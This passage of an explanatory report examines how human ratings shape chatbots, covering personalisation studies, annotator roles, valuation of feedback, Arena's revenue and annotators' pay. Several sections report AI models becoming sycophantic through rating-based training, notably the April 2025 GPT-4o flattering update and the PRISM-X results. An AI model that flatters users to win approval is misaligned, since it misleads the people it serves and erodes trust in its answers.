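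No model came close to suiting everyone. Among the Americans, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Rankings also depended on who was sampled. One model fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only those in Africa were. The participants all spoke English and skewed white, Western and educated, so the real range of preferences is probably wider. The models date from 2023 and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the rankings no longer matter much.

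A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested personalisation on 530 of the same participants about two years later. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard version of Meta's Llama. The second was the same model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third was also trained on that person's own ratings. The fourth was given a description of the person in its instructions.

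The personalised model learns a short string of numbers for each person, which the system places in front of each of that person's prompts as if it were ten extra words. The strings draw on a shared bank of patterns, so people with similar tastes get similar strings. Someone with no ratings on file gets a generic string. A rating therefore changes both the model for everybody and the rater's own version of it.

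On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the standard one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. So most of the gain came from training on a diverse group's feedback, and personalisation added about 1.5 points. The model that had only a description of the person did worse than the standard one, largely because its answers were shorter.

The small gap is reassuring, because pooling contradictory preferences could have made the model worse for everyone. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have learned which answers suit which topics, and so indirectly captured some individual differences. But the main models in the experiment were small, and a modest average gain from personalisation can still include large gains for a few people.

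This kind of training also reduces users' privacy, because the company needs to know which person gave which rating. A company that detaches ratings from user IDs, as Anthropic does, can't use them to tune the model to each user. Training then averages the tenant's preference for short letters with everyone else's.

Some methods weight groups instead of individuals. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritises the groups the model serves worst. If the 60 and the 40 in the example formed two groups, such a rule would push the gap between the scores to zero, and the model would write each letter half the time. The 40 would gain a lot, but only because somebody had decided to treat them as a group and to count groups equally. Newer data makes such weighting easier to attempt. Kirk and colleagues point to Community Alignment, a 2026 dataset with 233,000 comparisons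 from representative samples in five countries.

### When the measurement changes the answer

People's answers can change with how they are asked. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations minutes apart, and the two methods agreed on a favourite in 68.8% of trials. Behaviour matched stated favourites even less often. The model that someone spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A developer that treats long conversations as a sign of approval may promote a different model from the one its users would choose.

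The participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on deliberate judgements, such as ratings and stated preferences, at 74.2 out of 100. They rated methods that infer preferences from things like chat history, demographics or psychological traits at 52.5. The comparison was about personalisation, but it fits the general complaint about implicit feedback.

A developer can also use a model to simulate the participants. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it repeat the experiment. Its overall ranking of the four models correlated almost perfectly with the human ranking, but it predicted individual preferences poorly. It picked a participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when shown that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held the conversations itself. In those simulated conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best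 in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last in only 7.2%. It also stuck to safe subjects such as remote work, while the human participants brought up abortion and immigration.

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the researchers say better simulators exist. Still, a simulation can score very well on the overall ranking, the measure developers most often check, while losing nearly all the differences between contributors.

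### Three roles and what each requires

A rating that survives all this may still have no effect on the model if the developer has reserved the right to ignore it. Coyne's three roles for an annotator are useful here because each has practical consequences. The evidence role takes up two rows of the table because providing facts and reporting a community's views require different annotators.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | What to do with disagreement |
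|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extending the designers' judgement** | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy | Compare it with the designers' own answers | Treat it as error |
| **Evidence about facts** | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | See whether annotators agree | Usually take the majority view |
| **Evidence about a community's views** | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether the community would find the answer offensive | Agreement is a poor test, since the community may be divided | Keep the proportions |
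| **Authority** | A random, representative group | Whether the system should be allowed to give this answer | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers is a fair test | Use a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

InstructGPT belongs in the first row, as its researchers acknowledged. They favoured applicants who agreed with their judgements, with a soft threshold of 75% on one test, and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but OpenAI had chosen them partly for agreeing with its researchers, so an unscreened group might well have disagreed more.

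The instructions were less clear about the contractors' role. OpenAI asked them to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't say by whose standard. A contractor who found a refusal patronising had to guess whether to report their own view, the public's or OpenAI's. Coyne suspects such vagueness explains some of the disagreement among annotators that developers treat as noise.

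In Anthropic's early work, from 2022, annotators' judgements were closer to evidence. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not drop people for disagreeing. They also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the judgements they were paying for less independent.

Authority is the hardest role to earn. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has none, but that a group can have some if it is random or representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Coyne is writing about annotators, but by the same test users' ratings can't carry authority, however many there are, because users choose whether to rate. Arena's volunteer voters also select themselves. The tenant's click is at most evidence of what one tenant wanted. Good evidence still gives a developer a reason to change the model, even when its own staff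 preferred it as it was.

A company may be tempted to blur these roles by announcing that its users or a panel shaped the model, when it had screened out dissenters and kept the power to overrule the rest. If the model then causes harm, the contributors seem to share the blame. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". An assessor can check for it by asking the developer whether it removes contributors who disagree with its staff, and whether it can name a case where the contributors' verdict stood even though staff disliked it.

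Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. People who know the facts should judge whether a medicine dose is correct, and a sample of the community should judge whether a word is offensive. A representative group with real authority should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on a disputed election, perhaps after public deliberation. Coyne leaves tone of voice largely to the company, whose reputation and property are at stake.

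Someone still has to decide how much each kind of judgement counts in the final model, and Coyne concedes that this is a further question about authority. At Meta, engineers made that decision when they trained three versions of a model. They kept the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and set the weight for predicted Love reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores slipped in both versions, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. The users' reactions were the same in every case, so the engineers' choice of weight determined how much those reactions affected the model.

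### How ratings helped to make GPT-4o a flatterer

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of ordinary users' ratings changing a major model. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and its longer account of the episode shows that they also counted in the decision to launch.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talked with the model to look for anything odd, thought it felt slightly off. None of the formal tests before launch measured flattery, so OpenAI had to choose between good ratings and a few people's unease. It went with the ratings and later said this was the wrong call.

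The rollout finished on a Friday. Over the weekend, OpenAI reviewed early usage, internal signals and more user feedback, and by Sunday it concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Users' ratings helped to train the model, to get it released, and then to get it withdrawn. But OpenAI decided how much a thumbs-up counted in training and when to withdraw the update, and it chose to give users' approval in a short trial more weight than the testers' doubts. Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it did not announce the update in advance, so users had little chance of knowing that their ratings had a new role.

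OpenAI concluded that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In Coyne's terms, the company treated ratings as evidence and misread them. The episode also weakens Coyne's case for leaving tone to the company, because a company that decides the tone can still need evidence from the people who talk to its chatbot every day. A change of tone encouraged impulsive actions and negative emotions, and OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

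### Why developers shouldn't simply obey ratings

A developer could conclude from this that users had too much influence. If OpenAI had ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, perhaps nobody would have received the flattering update.

There is good evidence for caution in training models on users' judgements. In PRISM-X, models trained on people's ratings became more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, as scored by an AI model. Participants favoured both traits, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the answers. They favoured specific, concrete advice more strongly, and training increased that too. At Meta, training too hard for Love reactions produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted those reactions also sometimes marked down proper refusals, since people seldom react to a refusal with Love.

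Users can also give high ratings to answers that are wrong. The tenant may give a thumbs-up to a letter that confidently demands compensation the law doesn't provide, and only learn about the mistake when the landlord's solicitor replies. The letter also affects the landlord, who has no way to rate it.

So developers are right not to treat ratings as orders, but that doesn't settle how they should treat the people who give them. A developer can overrule a rating and still tell users what their ratings are for, how much weight they carry and why it sometimes sets them aside. The April ratings were only part of the feedback users gave OpenAI. OpenAI's first statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is also user feedback but takes longer to arrive.

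Users may not need to persuade the developer to change the model on matters of taste. OpenAI noted that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and pointed to custom instructions, where people can tell ChatGPT how to behave. A tenant who writes "keep letters short" there will probably get shorter letters the same day, which thumbs-down clicks can't guarantee, however many there are. The setting doesn't affect anyone else's letters, so it also avoids the 60–40 problem.

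A personal setting is unlikely to help when a rule applies to everyone, for example if the chatbot refuses to discuss withholding rent or gives landlords and tenants different advice about the same law. The tenants' union therefore has good reason to want a say in the policy itself. After the rollback, OpenAI promised an optional test phase for users who want to comment before a launch, and release notes that explain even subtle changes and their known limitations. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Neither statement committed the company to publishing how much weight ratings carry, or to giving any group of users a vote.

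## Estimating what feedback is worth and who receives the money

The company paid the tenant nothing for choosing the shorter letter. Judging whether it should have paid, and how much, requires an estimate of what the choice was worth. There are four main ways to make one, and their estimates for a single click can range from nothing to several dollars, mostly because they measure different things.

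| Method | Question it answers | How to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement cost** | What would the developer pay to get equivalent feedback elsewhere? | Find the price of a similar judgement from an annotator or an AI model |
| **Marginal value** | How much worse would the model be without this person's feedback? | Compare the model with and without it |
| **Shapley value** | What does this person add on average, over every order in which contributors could join? | Work out what they add in each order, then take the average |
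| **Revenue per contribution** | How much money comes in for each judgement? | Divide revenue by the number of judgements |

A developer deciding what to offer cares about replacement cost and marginal value. Contributors dividing a fund need figures that add up to the whole fund, as Shapley values do. Revenue per contribution is the easiest measure to misread and to calculate from a press release.

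### Two people who know the same thing

Suppose A and B are tenants who can each teach a model that people want short letters to their landlords, and C is a housing adviser who knows which repairs the law requires. A developer would earn $60 from a model trained on feedback from A, B, or both, because the second tenant adds nothing new. It would earn $30 with C's feedback alone, and $90 with feedback from C and one or both tenants.

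Without A, the developer has B and C and still earns $90, so A's marginal value is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. Without C, the developer's income falls to $60, so C's marginal value is $30. The three marginal values add up to $30, although the developer earned $90 from the feedback.

The Shapley value deals with this by imagining that people join one at a time, in every possible order.

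| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** |

Whichever tenant joins first gets credit for the $60, and each comes first in half the orders.

The developer has no reason to pay these amounts. It can truthfully tell A and B separately that it could manage with the other. Either of them would rather take a small sum than be left out, so the price falls towards the least A or B would accept for a few minutes of work. But if both refused, the developer would lose $60, so by bargaining together they could ask for anything up to that amount.

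Shapley values also depend on who is in the calculation. The figure of $30 each assumes that the contributors should share the whole $90. If the developer counts as a fourth participant, without whom the feedback earns nothing, the average over all 24 orders gives A and B $10 each, C $15 and the developer $55. If A and B then join as a single unit, they get $30 between them instead of $20, and the developer's share drops to $45.

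Contributors can also game the method. In the version without the developer, if A opens a second account and submits the same feedback again, three identical accounts split the $60 and A collects $40. Any fund that pays by Shapley value would need a way to detect duplicate accounts.

### How other people's data lowers the price

Economists have studied a similar problem with personal data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that wants to learn about two people who resemble each other. Anything one reveals is also partly about the other. Economists call this an externality, an effect on someone who has no part in the deal.

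Suppose, in their example, that full knowledge of each person is worth 1 to the platform. The first person values their privacy at 0.5 and the second values theirs at 2. The correlation between the two people is 0.9, so data from one reveals 81% (0.9 squared) of what there is to know about the other.

If the first person sells, the second has only 19% left to protect and will sell it for 0.38. Once the second sells, the first is in the same position and will accept 0.095. The platform pays a total of 0.475 for information worth 2 to it, while the two people lose privacy they valued at 2.5. The three together would therefore have been better off if nobody had sold.

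These low prices depend on strong assumptions. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and knows how much each person values privacy. At the prices above, neither person would sell if they expected the other to refuse. But when more than one outcome is possible, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the one it prefers. Refusing together would therefore help, but only if both keep to it. The platform could pay the first person slightly more than 0.5, which makes selling worthwhile whatever the second person does. It would then know 81% about the second person without paying them.

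In this model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make people worse off, even though one might expect rivals to bid the price up.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, reach a similar result in a different way. Their intermediary buys information about what shoppers are willing to pay and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. It has to compensate each shopper only for how their own data affects them, not for how it affects everyone else. As the number of shoppers grows, each one adds less to the total, and the gap between the value of the data and its price widens. With very many shoppers, the intermediary captures the entire value of the information. Their model assumes a single intermediary and shoppers who are alike at the start.

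Neither model is about chatbot ratings, and both apply to them only partly. Tenants A and B get low offers because the buyer gains little from a second copy of the same information, whereas people in the privacy models accept low offers because they have little privacy left to lose. Rating takes time, and an annotator's hour is worth no less to them because another annotator has already worked one. The privacy models therefore fit stored chats and implicit feedback fairly well, but fit paid annotation badly.

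The effect on other people may also be good. If the tenant's click improves the next model's letters, other tenants benefit. Bergemann and colleagues allow for this, since their shoppers can learn about their own tastes from other people's data. When the side effects are good, a low price may mean that people give too little feedback, and it doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed. In the model from Acemoglu and colleagues, the "price" includes any service the platform gives in return, so the letter about the boiler counts as payment.

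### Measuring the influence of real comparisons

Finding the marginal value of one preference comparison would mean training the reward model again without it. Doing that for every comparison in a large dataset is hopeless, so researchers use a shortcut called an influence function. It estimates how the model's error on a set of test comparisons would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

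influence = −(gradient of test error) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training error)

A gradient measures how an error changes as each parameter changes. The influence is negative, and the click useful, if adjusting the model to fit the tenant's click would also reduce its error on the test set; a click that would increase that error is harmful. H, the Hessian matrix, accounts for how sharply the error on the rest of the data would rise if the parameters moved.

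Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made this practical for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, partly by compressing the record kept for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and reversed some to favour longer answers. In a second dataset, they reversed some to favour flattery. Influence scores were better at identifying the altered comparisons than GPT-4o or standard outlier-detection methods.

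They then tried the method on data they hadn't altered. People checked 100 of the comparisons it flagged and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Flagging at that accuracy is useful for cleaning a dataset, since somebody can check each flagged item. It would be a poor basis for pay, because a developer that withheld money for every flagged comparison would have been wrong in 53 of those 100 cases.

The scores also depend heavily on the test set. To find the bias towards length, Min and colleagues tested the model on 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. The tenant's vote for a short letter would probably score well on that set, but the same vote could score as harmful on a set where the better answers were thorough. Influence scores also share a weakness with marginal value. If thousands of people have already taught the model to write short letters, one more person who does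 so will score close to zero.

Shapley values avoid the blind spot but need far more computation. Nine contributors can form 511 groups, each of which would need its own trained model, and 20 contributors can form over a million. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains only one model per contributor. The method measures how much each contributor's data changes the log-probability of an answer, then adds up the changes for any group.

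The sum is exact only if training is perfect, but in tests on four base models the error was at most twice the usual difference between two training runs on the same data. The researchers then valued nine sources of comparisons under three different reward models. The results broadly agreed, but two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart mainly under one of the three. Tamine and colleagues stress that a source's value depends on the measure chosen.

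Their contributors were not people but nine parts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the answers, and other models judged the results. Valuing individuals in the same way would take one training run for each person, and even then there would be so many groups to score that researchers could only sample them. For now the method can be used to compare datasets, or perhaps large groups of contributors, but not to measure what the tenant's one click was worth.

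Neither study puts a monetary value on feedback. A developer would still have to decide how much a small improvement in a reward model is worth to its business, and no developer has published such a figure.

### What a substitute would cost

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates replacement cost in dollars for the text that language models learn from before anyone rates their answers. The estimate is based on paying people to write the same number of words, typing at 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that wage, the text for the 64 models studied would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

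They meant the estimate to be low. The same method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, though its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce. But a high replacement cost doesn't show that developers would have paid it. At those prices, they would have used much less text, or none.

Preference comparisons are easier to price because developers buy them. Lambert's figure for 2026, a dollar or more each, is the best guide to what they pay. The person doing the work may get much less. Kandpal and Raffel cite 2023 estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation of all kinds. If a comparison takes two minutes, that is 3 cents to $1.67 each. Experts cost more. Sacra's analyst report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that the labour platform Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade answers, or $2 to $6.67 for two minutes.

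The tenant's click is probably closest to the lowest-paid annotation work, since almost anyone can compare two letters about a boiler. The match isn't exact, because the tenant knew what the letter was for but didn't have the instructions an annotator gets.

AI graders put a ceiling on all these prices. If a model's judgement costs a cent and a person's judgement of the same answers is worth 30 cents more to the developer, then the developer should pay the person at most 31 cents:

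highest price for a human judgement = price of an AI judgement + extra value of the human one

For routine comparisons, the extra value may be close to nothing. In the earlier example, suppose an AI grader can already predict that tenants want short letters. If A and B refuse together, the developer now loses nothing, so the $60 that gave them bargaining power is gone. C still has something to sell until an AI grader can also assess whether a letter gets housing law right.

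A and B may even have helped to create this competitor, because a grader trained on last year's human comparisons has learned from people like them. If so, the feedback they gave for free lowers the price they could charge for feedback today.

Human feedback can be worth more where AI judgements are consistently wrong. A dollar buys at least a hundred AI judgements, but if the model always prefers confident letters, they won't show that users dislike them. To find that out, developers still need people whose tastes or knowledge a model can't yet copy, and those contributors have the best case for higher pay.

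### What Arena's volunteers agree to

Arena is the best place to test these methods, because it turns unpaid votes into revenue and publishes some of the numbers. It began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and took its present name in January 2026. When LMArena announced the company, it admitted that it hadn't fully worked out the business model. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. These are reports on how a customer's model performs with real users, and they come with samples of the underlying feedback. Labs pay based on how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use, according to Sacra.

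Arena's voters get free use of the latest models. Felicis, an investor in Arena, says this is why people come and that their judgements contribute to Arena's revenue. The labelling company Scale AI opened a rival site on the same terms. In *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a Scale product manager told Bloomberg that contributors were unpaid but saw it as a perk to use models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

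Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own their prompts and the answers they receive. They also give Arena a perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use this content, to pass the licence on to others, and to "derive revenue or other remuneration" from it. The definition of content doesn't mention votes, but it covers any "other input to the Service", which probably includes them.

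Users get much weaker rights in return. They nominally own the answers but agree not to sell, license, distribute or even reproduce them. A tenants' union that collected its members' votes on Arena would have trouble using them. Arena's terms are harsher on this point than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly restrict the use of answers to build competing products.

The terms also ban anyone from paying or accepting compensation for votes, with good reason, since a developer could otherwise buy its way up the rankings. But paying Arena's voters would first require changing the terms, and finding a way to pay them that doesn't reward voting for a particular model.

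Arena is fairly open about this. In its *FAQ*, it tells voters that it shares their conversations with AI developers after removing identifying details, and that it earns money by selling evaluations. Voters who read it will understand the bargain better than most ChatGPT users understand theirs.

### Who gets the data from the votes

The company has become vaguer about how much data it will release to the public. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) promised to release all the votes behind its public rankings from July 2025, but only some of the conversations. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises only "a fraction of the data". In January 2026 LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published comparisons, or about 0.3% of the votes, though the smaller figure may not include everything it released.

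Developers get more, because they can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and Arena gives them conversations from these tests to help improve the models. Only 20% of comparisons have to be between public models, so up to 80% can involve an unreleased one. Much of what volunteers do on the site may therefore be product testing for AI companies.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies were getting most of the benefit. They analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Companies could also test several versions privately and publish only the best score, which made their models look better than they were. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama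 4.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's systems had capacity for, and that large labs submit more models because they make more. It also estimated that picking the best version gives an advantage of about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this advantage fades as new votes come in.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data goes to open models, mostly because they counted different models as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, which Singh and colleagues put at 8.9% in the paper. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

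The paper also contains evidence that the votes and conversations are valuable to developers. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues respond that the test's results closely track Arena's own rankings. The experiment suggests that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-style questions, but it provides less evidence about whether the data makes the model better at anything else.

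Both sides had interests at stake. Arena's reputation depends on its rankings, and many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena showed them too rarely.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all the data so that every developer could train on it. That would deal with the unfairness between developers and also benefit academic researchers. But voters would still be unpaid, and Arena would find it harder to charge for data that anyone could download. The release would also put far more private conversations online, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them.

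### What one vote earns

In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that revenue had reached an annualised rate of $100 million. The site had over 82 million total votes, over 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly visitors.

Dividing $100 million by 82 million votes gives about $1.22 a vote, but this isn't a reliable estimate because the revenue is an annualised rate from one moment in 2026, while the votes have accumulated since 2023. The rate also assumes that sales will continue at the same pace, but Arena's customers pay for what they use and may buy less next month.

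Other calculations are just as defensible. A list of posts from Arena (2026) dates the first 3 million votes to April 2025. If we add the 50 million reported in January 2026, about 29 million remain for the following six months, or roughly 60 million a year. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports an annualised revenue rate of $30 million in December 2025. If revenue rose steadily between these points, Arena had actually received about $37 million by the end of June.

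| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate ÷ all votes ever | $1.22 a vote |
| Yearly revenue rate ÷ votes a year at the early 2026 pace | about $1.67 a vote |
| Estimated revenue so far ÷ all votes ever | about $0.45 a vote |
| Yearly revenue rate ÷ all conversations ever | about $0.14 a conversation |

Arena counts 82 million votes, but The Next Web wrote that people had submitted "more than 10 million" evaluations, in an article published on the same day as Arena's own post. The statement is technically true, but the reporter may have used an old count or confused votes with the 10 million monthly visitors. Arena's figure is the better one to use because it is consistent with the 50 million votes the company reported in January.

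Even so, Arena's own numbers are a little strange. In September 2025 LMArena reported over 2 million votes a month. The total could have reached 50 million by January only if voting surged that autumn or the company changed what it counts. The January total includes votes on images and video, which might explain part of the jump.

All these figures are revenue, before costs. Arena hosts between eight and nine conversations for every vote, so people are using it largely as a free chatbot. Arena hasn't published what these conversations cost, or how much of that the AI companies pay. If each conversation cost Arena 5 cents, it would spend about 43 cents per vote. The free access is a cost to Arena and a benefit to voters, so anyone calculating what voters are owed should count it.

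The other methods give different estimates. Buying 82 million comparisons from annotators at a dollar each would cost $82 million, which is not far from Arena's yearly revenue rate. But no customer needs 82 million. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes, and a lab could buy that many comparisons for perhaps $1,000. Presumably the labs pay Arena for things they can't easily get from annotators, such as questions from millions of real users and a ranking that other people trust.

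After 3,000 votes, one more narrows the margin of error on a model's rating by less than 0.02%. Nobody will notice if one voter leaves, but Arena has nothing new to sell if they all do. The voters are in the same position as A and B, except that there are millions of them and they have no simple way to act together.

So the money goes to Arena, and through it to staff, suppliers and investors, who valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January 2026. AI companies get better models and results to quote in their announcements. People who create data often go unpaid. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, looked at 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 7 paid the people who had created the data. Reddit, for example, receives $60 million a year from Google for posts that its users wrote for free.

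If Arena had no costs and divided all its revenue equally among its 10 million monthly visitors, each would get about $10 a year. Someone who uses the site in place of a $20 monthly subscription already gets more than that in free service. The few people who vote hundreds of times a month, or who ask expert questions that no annotator would think of, have a better case that they are underpaid, but Arena doesn't publish how votes are distributed among its users.

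## Checking what paid annotators earn and how they are managed

Unlike the tenant or Arena's voters, a professional annotator is paid to compare the tenant's two letters. A job advert is a poor guide to the annotator's earnings. The advertised rate usually covers only time spent on tasks, and the company that posts the advert often works within a budget set by another company.

### Who sets the price and who answers for it

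Instructions pass down a chain of companies. Money follows the same route, and each company keeps some of it:

AI developer → labour platform → staffing firm (in some chains) → annotator

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes one such chain. It is a study of US data workers by the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America.

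| Level | Example | What it usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI developer** | Google | Budget, volume, deadlines, and often the guidelines and software |
| **Labour platform** | GlobalLogic, part of Japan's Hitachi | Who gets work, how fast they must do it, how to score it |
| **Staffing firm** | Digitive, Cynet | Wage, holidays, sick leave |
| **Annotator** | A rater comparing two answers | Whether to accept |

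GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. These firms often hire people as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get no paid time off even when they are ill. As a result, two people rating the same Google product can work on different terms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that GlobalLogic makes the staffing firms bid against one another.

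In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva of the Dutch research group SOMO counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The count relied on public information, so the true number is probably higher. Amazon appeared to use 18 firms, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The intermediaries have far fewer customers to choose from, and a single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue.

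The labour platform Appen is an example of how this dependence can affect wages. Its US raters, who were training the model now called Gemini, won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the rise, but it may make other suppliers wary of raising pay.

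Clients tend to deny responsibility for annotators. Meta's lawyers have argued that the workers suing the company in Kenya were never its employees, according to *Kenya*, a case summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC). *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes a mismatch between where companies extract value from data work and where the law places accountability for it.

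The clients' position has some merit, since a company that hires a cleaning firm doesn't normally run the cleaners' payroll, but it weakens as the client takes over more of the management. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a former worker at Sama, an outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi, says that staff on Meta projects used Meta's software for everything except attendance. Meta's tracking system also recorded their output and even their bathroom breaks. Neither company responded to Arends before publication.

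An assessor should therefore ask the developer which suppliers it uses, who writes the guidelines and whose software measures the work. The suppliers' names may be hard to get. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services used for their models.

### Working out real hourly pay

Real hourly pay is what is left after dividing by all the hours the job takes:

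real hourly pay = (earnings − costs of working) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Unpaid hours include training, qualification tests and time spent at the screen waiting for a task. Waiting counts only if the annotator has to stay ready to start, so it doesn't count if they can go out and come back to the same task the next day.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which gives $435 a week. Of the respondents, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time.

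| Unpaid hours in the week | All hours | Real hourly pay on $435 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | $15.00 |
| 3 of waiting | 32 | $13.59 |
| 8 of waiting | 37 | $11.76 |
| 8 of waiting, 2 of training and tests | 39 | $11.15 |

The two hours of training in the last row are an assumption, because the published results don't include a typical figure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity convert the $435 into $22,620 a year, which assumes work in all 52 weeks. Eight weeks without a project would cut the annual figure to $19,140.

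Costs matter most for contractors. Those in the survey reported a median of $20.50 an hour, close to the $21 for full-time employees and above the $14.60 for part-time employees, the largest group. But US contractors also pay the employer's half of social security and Medicare taxes, about $1.50 an hour at that rate, and have no right to overtime pay or the minimum wage.

Unpaid tests at the start of a project can lower an annotator's real hourly pay a lot if the project is short. Suppose a platform offers $40 an hour after six unpaid hours of tests. An annotator who then works 100 hours earns $37.74 an hour, counting the tests. If the project ends after 10 hours, they earn $25 an hour. A person who fails the tests is paid nothing for the six hours.

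For piecework, the assessor also needs to time the tasks. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Medellín, told AFP (2025) that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. At 25 cents a task, a worker would earn $15 an hour if each task took one minute, but only $3 an hour if each took five.

The survey's figures are not estimates for all US annotators. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then spread it on social media and through workers' networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Respondents included search raters and content writers as well as people who judge chatbots. The report also has inconsistencies, such as giving the contractor share as 23% in one place and 19% in another. But the method is clear enough for anyone to repeat on a particular platform, and an assessor would learn more about that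 platform from 20 annotators' diaries of one ordinary week than from the national median.

### Pay in Nairobi and pay for lawyers

The Sama worker whom Arends interviewed and calls Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax. Grace's night shift ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. At 22 shifts a month, that is about $1.31 an hour.

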